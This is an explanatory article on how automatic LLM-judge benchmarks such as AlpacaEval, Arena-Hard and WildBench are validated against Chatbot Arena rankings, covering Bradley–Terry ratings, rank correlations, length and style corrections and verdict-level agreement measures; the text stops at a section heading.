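# Validating automatic judges by rank correlation with Chatbot Arena

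## Judges, Arena ratings and rank correlation

Chat models are language models that answer open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining an error message. These requests have no answer key, so researchers mostly evaluate the responses by asking people or by using a second language model, called the judge, to compare them. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, shows visitors two responses from unnamed models, records which one they prefer, and ranks the models from the votes. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench use a judge instead, and their developers defend it largely by showing that its ranking of models resembles Arena's.

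The resemblance can be very close. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, report a correlation of 0.98 with Arena, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. And yet a judge of this kind may disagree with people about many of the single responses that went into its ranking. That sounds like a contradiction, and it isn't one, but seeing why takes some knowledge of what a judge does, what an Arena rating is and what a rank correlation counts. (A model that somebody is ranking, together with its settings, is a "system" from here on, which keeps it apart from the model that does the judging.)

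### From two responses to a win rate

A judge is an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints its judge prompt in full. The prompt contains the user's request, two responses labelled A and B, and instructions to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also includes an instruction not to be swayed by the order of the responses, their length or the assistants' names. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict in a fixed format that a program can read: A, B, or C for a tie.

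Telling a judge to ignore the order of the responses is not enough. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar responses, and showed every pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, gave the same verdict in both orders in only 65% of cases. It favoured whichever response came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%, with Claude-v1 favouring the first response three times out of four. This is a harsh test, since even people could not always tell the responses apart, but the effect also appeared with responses from different systems. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the open model Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan, it rated the first answer as more detailed in both orders.

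There are two usual ways to correct for position bias. The more cautious one is to run the judge twice, with the order swapped, and declare a winner only if the same response wins both times. Zheng and colleagues count inconsistent verdicts as a tie. The other is to run the judge only once, with the responses in random order. Suppose two systems are equally good and the judge picks the first response 65% of the time. A system that always came first would win 65% of its comparisons. With random order, it comes first half the time and wins the correct 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 35% = 50%. Individual verdicts are still just as skewed, but the skew no longer favors one system over the whole set.

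AlpacaEval uses random order. It has a fixed set of 805 instructions, and for each one the judge compares the system's response with that of a baseline model, the same opponent for every system (GPT-4 Turbo, in the version that Dubois and colleagues describe). Instead of a bare A or B, this judge outputs a probability that the system's response is the better one. The win rate is the average:

win rate = 100 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

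where pᵢ is the judge's probability on instruction i. With three instructions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the win rate is 60%. A judge that outputs only wins and losses fits the same formula, with each p equal to 1 or 0. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if system and baseline trade places a win rate of 60% becomes 40%.

Comparing every system with one fixed baseline saves money because it requires fewer verdicts. The alternative is to compare every system with every other and score each by its share of wins over all its opponents, which Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the win ratio in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. With n systems, m requests and both orders, this takes m × n × (n − 1) verdicts, or about 1.26 million for 40 systems and 805 requests. Comparing each of the 40 with an outside baseline, again in both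 orders, takes 64,400. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that every score depends on how a system performs against one particular opponent.

Some judges score each response on its own, say from 1 to 10, instead of comparing responses, and the benchmark averages the scores. This scales well because adding a system requires judging only that system's responses, but Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss subtle differences between two systems and may shift when the judge model changes.

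### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, and on 28 January 2026 it announced that it was dropping the "LM" from its name. In *$100M in eight months*, a post of 29 June 2026, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported that the platform had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month. The company's figures cover the whole platform, which also ranks image and video generators, so only some of the votes concern chat models.

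Arena collects its data in battles. A visitor types their own request, and the site picks two systems and shows their responses side by side without names. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one does better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The names appear only after the vote, and the site then draws a new pair. Visitors can also choose the two systems themselves in another mode. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the public ranking excludes votes from that mode and any votes cast after the visitor has seen the names.

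Ranking systems by their share of wins would be unfair because they face different opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site deliberately collects more votes on pairs of systems with similar performance, where the order is most uncertain. A strong system that mostly faces other strong systems would then look mediocre.

The Bradley–Terry model deals with this. It gives each system one number, its strength s, and derives the chance that system i beats system j from the difference between the two strengths:

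P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If the strengths are equal, i's chance of winning is one half. If i is stronger by 0.5, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 1 / 1.607, or about 62%. If i is stronger by 1, it is about 73%. The chance depends only on the difference in strength, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change it.

Arena records votes, not strengths, so it uses the formula to estimate the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. With only two systems, if i wins 622 of 1,000 battles, the best-fitting difference in strength is ln(622/378), or about 0.5. With many systems, the strengths are fitted to all the pairs at once, which corrects for the quality of each system's opponents. This also lets the model predict the results of pairings that have rarely or never occurred. If A is stronger than B by 0.5 and B is stronger than C by 0.8, then A is stronger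 than C by 1.3 and should beat it about 79% of the time, even if the two have never met in a battle. Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would draw that pair, so that frequently drawn pairs do not dominate the result.

The formula does not account for ties. Chiang and colleagues work mainly with wins and losses, and note that their approach extends to ties. The formula also assumes that a single number is enough to describe each system, which may not hold if, for instance, A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. They accept that this assumption may be false, and compute their confidence intervals with a method that remains valid for large samples even if it is false.

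Older accounts of Arena refer to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Like Bradley–Terry, Elo converts a rating difference into a probability of winning, but on a scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, so a Bradley–Terry strength difference of 0.5 corresponds to about 87 Elo points. Elo updates the ratings after each game, which makes the ranking depend on the order of the games, and Gao and colleagues leave it out of their experiments for this reason. The Bradley–Terry fit uses all the votes together. A University of Michigan (2025) news article dates Arena's switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry to December 2023, and Chiang and colleagues attribute the switch to Bradley–Terry ratings being better for statistical estimation.

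Because the ratings are estimates, the ranks are uncertain too. Since November 2025, Arena has listed a raw rank and a rank spread next to each score. The raw rank is the system's place in the order of scores, and the rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the confidence intervals allow. Anyone who correlates a benchmark with "the Arena ranking" is treating one column of uncertain numbers as the true ranking.

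### Why developers want a substitute for votes

Votes are slow to collect. Chiang and colleagues counted about 8,000 per system on average as of January 2024, when the whole site received one to two thousand a day. Even if a new system had appeared in every battle, it would have needed four to eight days to reach that average. The site is far bigger now, but voting can still be too slow for developers. Someone training a model may have a dozen intermediate versions and want to know by tomorrow which one to continue from. Gao and colleagues say that automatic rankings are commonly used for this kind of comparison, between versions fine-tuned from the same model. Dubois and colleagues say that Arena cannot be used for model development because many live human evaluations would cost too much.

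A judge with a fixed set of requests can run overnight, and anyone with access to the same judge can repeat the comparison. It also writes down its reasons, which Zheng and colleagues list as an advantage alongside scale, whereas Arena voters only click a button. These advantages matter little if the judge's ranking is wrong, so benchmark developers need something to check it against, and Arena is the obvious candidate. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard", probably biased in its own ways but the largest public human evaluation available.

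### Comparing two rankings

AlpacaEval win rates and Arena ratings are on different scales, and the relation between a winning chance and a rating is curved. Dubois and colleagues therefore compare only the order of the systems instead of using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely a relation fits a straight line. The two common measures of agreement between rankings both run from −1, for exactly reversed rankings, to 1, for identical ones.

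Spearman's ρ looks at how far each system has moved. If there are n systems and no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between system i's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Kendall's τ looks at pairs of systems instead. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

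To account for ties, Gao and colleagues use a version that divides the same numerator by √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂)), where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the judge's ranking and the human ranking.

Take five systems, and a judge that agrees with Arena about everything except which of Q and R is better:

| System | Arena rank | Judge rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
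| Q | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Five systems make ten pairs, and the rankings agree on nine and disagree on one, so τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The two values differ even though they reflect the same single mistake, so comparing a ρ from one paper with a τ from another doesn't show which judge is better. Gao and colleagues note that ρ is more widely used.

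The kind of mistake also affects τ and ρ differently. If the judge swaps P with Q and R with S, two pairs are in the wrong order, which gives τ = 0.6, while ρ = 0.8. If it instead lifts R from third place to first and leaves everything else in order, two pairs are again wrong and τ is still 0.6, but ρ falls to 0.7. This is because ρ squares the rank differences, so one long move lowers ρ more than several short ones that add up to the same distance.

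Whether a value is high depends on the number of systems. Among 40 systems, swapping one pair of neighbours leaves ρ at 0.9998. A ρ of 0.98 corresponds to squared rank differences totalling about 213, as if each system were a little over two places from its Arena rank. Neither formula accounts for the size of the gaps between systems, so swapping two neighbours that Arena ratings barely distinguish lowers the correlation as much as swapping two with a wide gap between them.

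ρ and τ measure system-level agreement, which is how closely a judge's ranking of systems matches the ranking from human votes. Verdict-level agreement is how often a judge's individual verdicts match human verdicts on the same responses. ρ and τ are calculated from the rankings alone. In the five-system example, a benchmark the size of AlpacaEval would yield 4,025 verdicts, which would be averaged into five win rates, and only the order of those win rates would affect ρ and τ.

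## How AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench justify their judges

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench each use a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and at least one baseline model. Their other details differ, which affects how to interpret their correlations with Chatbot Arena, because the developers chose some of those details partly for the correlation they produced.

### AlpacaEval and its length adjustment

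AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, and its developers chose the 805 instructions to represent what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. Most of them are short and fairly easy. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that 6% are coding tasks, 3% are mathematics, and more than 20 are requests for recipes. GPT-4 Turbo generates the baseline responses and also acts as the judge.

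AlpacaEval's developers at first did not adjust for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, anyone could raise their system's score by making its answers longer. Dubois and colleagues think human voters would probably have been harder to exploit, so they ask what the win rate would be if the system's responses were as long as the baseline's.

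Responses of equal length don't exist for most instructions, so the judge can't simply compare them. Instead, Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the verdicts they already have. It predicts the chance that the judge prefers system m to baseline b on instruction x:

P = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ × tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term, θₘ − θ_b, is the general difference in quality between the system and the baseline. The second term is the effect of length, where Δ is the length of the system's response minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φₘ is how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this system. The tanh function squeezes the length difference into the range from −1 to 1, so another paragraph counts for less if the response is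 already much longer. In the last term, γₓ is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how much that difficulty changes this system's chance of winning.

If both responses have the same length, Δ is 0, tanh(0) is 0 and the middle term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average of what remains:

adjusted win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ )

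Suppose a system is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.5, but writes longer responses, and the judge likes that, with φₘ = 1.5. On three invented instructions the calculation looks like this:

| Instruction | Δ / σ | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted chance of winning | Chance at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.3 | 72% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 55% | 38% |
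| 3 | 2 | 1.45 | −0.3 | 66% | 31% |

For the first instruction, the full sum is −0.5 + 1.14 + 0.3 = 0.94, which the logistic function turns into 72%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2, which gives 45%. The average across instructions is 64% with the length term and 38% without it, so a system that seemed to beat the baseline now loses to it. The length difference for the third instruction is twice that for the first, but because of tanh, the length term is only about a quarter larger.

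The regression accounts for response length but can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a system's longer responses win because they contain more of what the user needed, the adjustment may remove some credit the system deserved. Among their simplifying assumptions, Dubois and colleagues include the goal of comparing responses as if they had the same length.

Like an ordinary win rate, the adjusted score is symmetric and gives the baseline 50% against itself. Dividing the raw win rate by response length would usually break this symmetry. Dubois and colleagues also estimate the difficulty of each instruction once and then fit every system separately, so adding a system to the leaderboard doesn't change the other systems' scores.

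Dubois and colleagues also addressed a trick that the length adjustment makes possible. A developer could cut most responses down to a few characters and leave intact only the good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The truncated responses would lose, the regression would attribute those losses to length, and the system would look excellent after adjustment to equal length. When they did this to responses from GPT-4, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the adjusted one 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large values of φₘ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the system's quality first and to length second. This lowered the adjusted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

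For their main test, Dubois and colleagues gave the same systems different instructions about length. Each system answered normally, then with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, then with a request for as much detail as possible. These are the win rates, in percent, for four of the six systems:

| System | Raw: normal | Raw: brief | Raw: detailed | Adjusted: normal | Adjusted: brief | Adjusted: detailed |
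|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by more than 40 points. The adjustment reduces that to about 10 points, and the typical spread across the three prompts, relative to the average score, falls from 25% to 10%. Claude 2.1's adjusted win rate still ranges from 18.2% to 30.3%, enough to put it below or above Mixtral. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a system trying to be brief can leave out something important.

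The adjustment also brings AlpacaEval closer to Arena, raising ρ from 0.94 to 0.98 across the 38 systems that appeared on both leaderboards. The formula for ρ gives roughly 0.94 if every system is four places away from its Arena rank, and 0.98 if every system is two places away. Among the leading systems, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained the most, climbing 20 places on the leaderboard of 19 March 2024. Its responses were a little over half as long as the baseline's. Several fine-tuned open models with long responses fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward long responses.

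Dubois and colleagues resampled the data to test whether the rise in correlation could be due to chance, and got a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also tried simpler corrections for length. Dividing the win rate by a function of length gave a ρ of 0.96, and averaging separately over the longer and the shorter responses gave 0.95. They preferred the regression partly because its correlation was higher, so they used Arena both to choose the method and to test it.

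### How Arena-Hard selects and judges its prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues, who also worked on Arena, introduced Arena-Hard in an April 2024 blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, as a cheap way to estimate how a system would do on Arena. Their later paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), explains more fully how they select prompts, a procedure they call BenchBuilder.

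BenchBuilder starts with 200,000 user prompts from Arena and removes duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. A separate model then converts each prompt into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and a clustering program groups similar prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checks each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The prompt "Yo, what up my brother" has none, a question about who was president of the United States in 1975 has four, and a request for a program that counts the faces in every frame of a video has all seven.

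Li and colleagues remove prompts with fewer than six of the qualities and topics with an average below five, which leaves more than 500 topics. They pick 250 of these at random and take two prompts from each to make the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts labelled by GPT-3.5, only 17.9% had six or more of the qualities, so this filter would exclude most Arena prompts. Lin and colleagues classify over 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging.

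This filter raises the correlation considerably. Li and colleagues compared Arena-Hard with two sets of 500 prompts drawn at random from Arena, judging each prompt once. Arena-Hard's ρ with the Arena ranking was 0.947, while the random sets had only 0.647 and 0.725, even though their prompts are much closer to what Arena's voters ask. If the prompt is a greeting, most systems give almost the same reply and the verdict depends on little more than chance. A prompt that only good systems can handle makes the differences between systems easier to judge. The correlation therefore depends on the prompts as well as the judge, and the same judge could have a far lower correlation with another set.

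The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two responses on a five-point scale: A much better, A slightly better, about equal, B slightly better or B much better. A heavy loss lowers a system's score more than a narrow one. The judge compares every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per system.

Li and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts on all systems and convert each system's strength into a win rate against the baseline. They estimate the uncertainty of these win rates by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, recompute every score, and do this 100 times. In the April 2024 table, for instance, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 63%.

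The choice of judge also matters when the prompts and systems are held fixed. Li and colleagues tried four judges and compared the resulting rankings with Arena's English ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a ρ of 0.952, GPT-4 Turbo 0.932, Claude 3 Opus 0.770 and Llama 3 70B 0.705. These differences support using Arena as a test, because they show that a judge can fail it. In the blog post, Li and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus disagreed. Claude was more lenient, especially in coding and mathematics, and often treated errors that led to a wrong answer as minor.

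Arena-Hard also has its own correction for style. Li and colleagues add four style features to the Bradley–Terry model, namely the length of the response and how densely it uses headings, bold text and lists:

P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄ )

The β values are the strengths of the systems, each Z is the difference between the two responses in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the judge. As in AlpacaEval, the corrected ranking uses only the strengths. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), which Li and colleagues then normalise. A gap of 20 tokens (the word pieces that language models process) gives 20 / 1,020, or about 0.02, for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20 / 60, or about 0.33, for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. AlpacaEval would treat the two cases alike because its length term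 depends on the absolute difference. Arena-Hard also estimates one effect of length for all systems, while AlpacaEval estimates one for each system.

Li and colleagues tested style control much as Dubois and colleagues had tested their own correction. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to explain everything in as much detail as possible, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, it fell slightly, from 41.7% to 39.8%. Telling the model to use as much formatting as possible barely changed the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one to 34.9%. Either style control overcorrects here or the heavy formatting made the responses worse.

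### What 89.1% and 98.6% measure

Two figures circulate for how well Arena-Hard matches human preferences, 89.1% and 98.6%. Only the 98.6% is a correlation, so it is not a newer value of the same measure.

Li and colleagues introduced a measure they call agreement because they think Spearman's ρ ignores how uncertain the rankings are. It uses every pair of systems that Arena separates with 95% confidence. A pair scores 0 if the benchmark doesn't separate the two systems with confidence. Otherwise, it scores +1 if the benchmark ranks them in the same order as Arena and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order. Agreement is the average score. For example, if 92 of 100 pairs score +1, 2 score −1 and 6 score 0, agreement is (92 − 2) / 100 = 90%.

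This agreement measure resembles Kendall's τ, which also subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order. But τ counts all pairs, including those that Arena can hardly separate, which are the easiest to get wrong. Agreement can therefore be high even when τ is much lower.

The paper defines agreement a little differently from the blog post. A pair scores 0 if either Arena or the benchmark doesn't separate the two models with confidence, and the average includes all pairs. Arena-Hard separates only 87.4% of the pairs with confidence, so its agreement under this definition could never be higher than 87.4%. Li and colleagues report 90.9% and 98.6%, so they can't have calculated those figures this way. The blog post's definition fits them better.

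All the results below are for the same 20 systems:

| Where | Arena ranking | Style control | Agreement | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | English | No | 89.1% | 0.941 | not given |
| Paper | English | No | 90.9% | 0.932 | 0.800 |
| Paper | English, hard prompts | No | 98.6% | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| Paper | English, hard prompts | On both sides | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 |

The first two rows use Arena's English ranking of 13 April 2024. The other two use only Arena's battles over hard prompts, and in the last row Li and colleagues also apply style control to both the human votes and the judge's verdicts. The figure 98.6% appears three times, twice as an agreement and once as a ρ. The abstracts of the 2024 paper and its conference version, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), describe it as a correlation with human preference rankings,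 a term that is correct only for the last row. The 2024 paper's conclusion describes it as an agreement.

The rise from 89.1% to 98.6% is therefore weak evidence that the judge got better, because most of it comes from comparing Arena-Hard with a different Arena ranking. Li and colleagues sensibly argue that a benchmark made of hard prompts should resemble human preferences on hard prompts, but the change makes their claim narrower. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so a τ of 0.937 means that about 6 pairs are in the wrong order. Against the general English ranking, τ is 0.800 and 19 pairs are in the wrong order.

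Version 2 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, and its judges are now GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto*, a summary of the project's code repository. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page dates the last data update to 1 May 2025. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, credits the new version with a 98.6% correlation, but that figure comes from the 2024 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It can't be assumed to hold for version 2, because both the prompts and the judge strongly affected the result in Li and colleagues' own tests.

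### WildBench: checklists, three baselines and a length rule

WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between chatbots and real users. Lin and colleagues kept English conversations of at most five turns, removed toxic ones and near-duplicates, and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and Lin and colleagues removed those that all three rated easy. They then drew 1,500 tasks at random, and human review reduced these to 1,024. The average prompt, including the earlier conversation, has about 3,400 characters, compared with about 400 in Arena-Hard and 165 in AlpacaEval. The mix of topics roughly follows that of WildChat, so coding doesn't dominate as it does in Arena-Hard.

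WildBench's main novelty is a checklist for each task. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus write five to ten questions about what a good response should contain, and people review them. For example, one task is to write a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the effects of the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers whether the essay is long enough, includes the references and has a clear structure. The judge gets the checklist along with the responses and has to write out its analysis before it decides. When Lin and colleagues removed the checklists, the Pearson correlation between one of WildBench's scores and Arena ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905. The effect is modest, and its exact size is unclear because their main table gives 0.940 for the same score with checklists.

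For WB-Reward, one of WildBench's two scores, the judge compares a system's response with a baseline's and gives the system 1 if its response is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. The three baselines, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B, differ in strength. GPT-4o scored 1.5, 46.3 and 59.3 against these baselines, in that order, for an average of 35.7 on a scale where 100 would mean much better every time.

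Using three baselines reduces the score's dependence on any one opponent but does not eliminate it. Llama 3 70B scores slightly higher than Claude 3 Opus, 21.0 to 20.1. It does better than Opus against Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo but worse against Haiku. With Haiku as the only baseline, Opus would rank higher, as it does on Arena.

For WB-Score, the judge sees one response at a time and rates it from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 and double the result, so a borderline response rated 5 gets 0 and a good one rated 8 gets 6. This spreads the scores out but doesn't change the order of the systems or any correlation. WB-Score costs about $5 and takes about ten minutes per system, while WB-Reward costs three to four times as much.

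The length rule is simpler than the regressions the other two benchmarks use. If the judge finds one response slightly better, but that response is more than K characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie. With K = 500, a slight win for a 2,600-character response over a 2,000-character one earns no points. A much better response keeps its win at any length, and a slightly better one keeps its win if it is shorter.

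Lin and colleagues tried several values of K and recommend 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human judgments. A benchmark tuned on Arena will probably match Arena a little better than it would match fresh votes. This matters little here because the length rule hardly changes the result. Compared with no length rule, K = 500 raises the Pearson correlation over all systems from 0.973 to 0.976 and lowers ρ from 0.978 to 0.974.

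The Arena ratings in this comparison are those for hard English prompts on 20 May 2024. Only 14 systems had results on every benchmark that Lin and colleagues wanted to compare, and they also report the top six separately:

| Score | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | ρ, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (K = 500) | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
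| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

The abstract's figures, 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score, come from the first column. They are Pearson correlations over six systems, so they aren't comparable with AlpacaEval's ρ of 0.98 over 38 systems. WB-Reward leads in all three columns, but WB-Score leads the older benchmarks only in the first. Over all 14 systems, WB-Score has a lower ρ than Arena-Hard and raw AlpacaEval, and a lower Pearson correlation than both versions of AlpacaEval.

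Length control raised AlpacaEval's ρ from 0.94 to 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues measured it, but in this table it lowers ρ from 0.960 to 0.924. With only 14 systems, a few changes in rank are enough to produce this drop. Still, the drop means that the earlier improvement is not a fixed property of the method.

### The argument behind the correlations

Later benchmarks make the same kind of case. Auto-Arena's developers report a correlation of 92.14% with Arena, and those of Decentralized Arena, which appeared at the ACL 2026 conference, report up to 97% with 66 systems. The reasoning usually stays implicit, but it has four steps:

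1. Arena records what people prefer.
2. The benchmark ranks systems in nearly the same order as Arena.
3. The match will also hold for systems that were not part of the comparison.
4. So the judge can stand in for people.

The correlations show only that the benchmarks rank models much as Arena does. To justify comparing against Arena, the developers rely on its reputation and size. Dubois and colleagues treat it as an imperfect standard that they want to approximate, while Li and colleagues assume for their calculations that it is the "ground truth". Lin and colleagues add that WildBench and Arena both get their tasks from real users on the web. They concede that the two groups of users can't be matched exactly, but consider Arena the best comparison available.

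The third step makes a benchmark useful, since nobody needs a judge to rank systems that Arena has already ranked. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, a copy of the project's description, recommends the benchmark to people who want to know how their own model would do on Arena. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark as a forecast of a system's long-run performance and score it as one. From the bootstrapped scores, they calculate the probability the benchmark gives to one system being better than another. They then average the squared difference between that probability and the outcome on Arena, which is 1 or 0, over all pairs. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. A benchmark that gives the better system a 90% chance gets 0.01 for that pair, and one that gives it 60% gets 0.16. If the favourite is the weaker system, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, so a confident error is penalized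 more than a hesitant one. Arena-Hard scored 0.07 and length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.11.

But the 20 systems in this test already had Arena ratings, so it shows how well the benchmark fits known results but not how well it predicts new ones. Lin and colleagues come closer to addressing this by singling out the top six systems, arguing that future systems will mostly compete with those at the top. That is a reason to care more about the top of the ranking, but it doesn't test any future system either. The list of systems with Arena-Hard scores kept growing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* entry in a database of benchmark results contains 72 systems, and the two with the highest scores are OpenAI models from September 2024, five months after the Arena snapshot used for the 89.1% figure.

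Length-controlled AlpacaEval and WildBench both correlate strongly with Arena, but they disagree on whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct-SimPO is better than the much larger Llama 3 70B. The smaller model is a version of Llama 3 8B with additional training on preferences between responses. AlpacaEval gives it 44.7% and the larger model 34.4%, while WildBench gives it 14.0 and the larger model 21.0. Lin and colleagues blame AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and the way it prompts its judge. If Arena's order is the standard, at least one of the benchmarks must be wrong about this pair. Their correlations could not show which benchmark was wrong, because the smaller model has no Arena rating in Lin and colleagues' table and so was not among the 14 systems.

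The strength of the claim in the fourth step depends on what "stand in for people" means. Li and colleagues have a limited use in mind, since developers generally want a benchmark to help them choose between models, not to certify how good a model is. For that purpose, the judge has to rank the systems correctly, and it may not matter if people would have disagreed with many of its individual verdicts.

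## Agreement on single verdicts and agreement on rankings

Testing whether a judge can rank systems well despite such disagreements requires measuring both kinds of agreement for the same judges. Agreement on rankings can be measured with ρ and τ, but the choice of measure for single verdicts is less obvious because the result depends heavily on how one treats ties.

### Accuracy and Cohen's κ

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues calculate it with and without ties. With ties, there are three possible verdicts, and inconsistent verdicts count as ties. Without ties, they drop every comparison in which the judge or the person didn't pick a winner. Guessing would score about 33% with ties and 50% without.

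Measuring accuracy without ties can make a judge that often calls ties look good. On about 3,000 Arena votes from 2023, GPT-4 matched 87% of the votes when ties were left out, GPT-3.5 matched 83% and Claude matched 84%. GPT-3.5 and Claude called far more ties, so their figures cover only 1,567 and 1,475 comparisons, compared with 1,944 for GPT-4. With ties included, GPT-4 matched 64% of the votes, GPT-3.5 matched 54% and Claude matched 53%.

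Cohen's κ corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of comparisons on which the judge and the person agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were independent. Multiplying how often the judge gives each verdict by how often people give it, then adding the products, gives Pₑ. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

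Suppose users vote on 100 battles, choosing the left response 50 times and the right 50 times. The judge chooses left 42 times and right 42 times, and calls 16 ties. It agrees with the users on 58 battles. Then Pₒ = 0.58, Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.42 + 0 × 0.16 = 0.42, and κ = 0.16 / 0.58, or about 0.28. The judge's accuracy is 58% with ties included and 58 / 84 = 69% without them. Even if the judge had matched the user every time it picked a winner, κ would only have been 0.72, because the users never call a tie and so the judge's 16 ties all count as disagreements.

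Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is very common. If people prefer the left response in 90% of comparisons, a judge that always answers "left" has an accuracy of 90% but a κ of 0.

### How often people agree with each other

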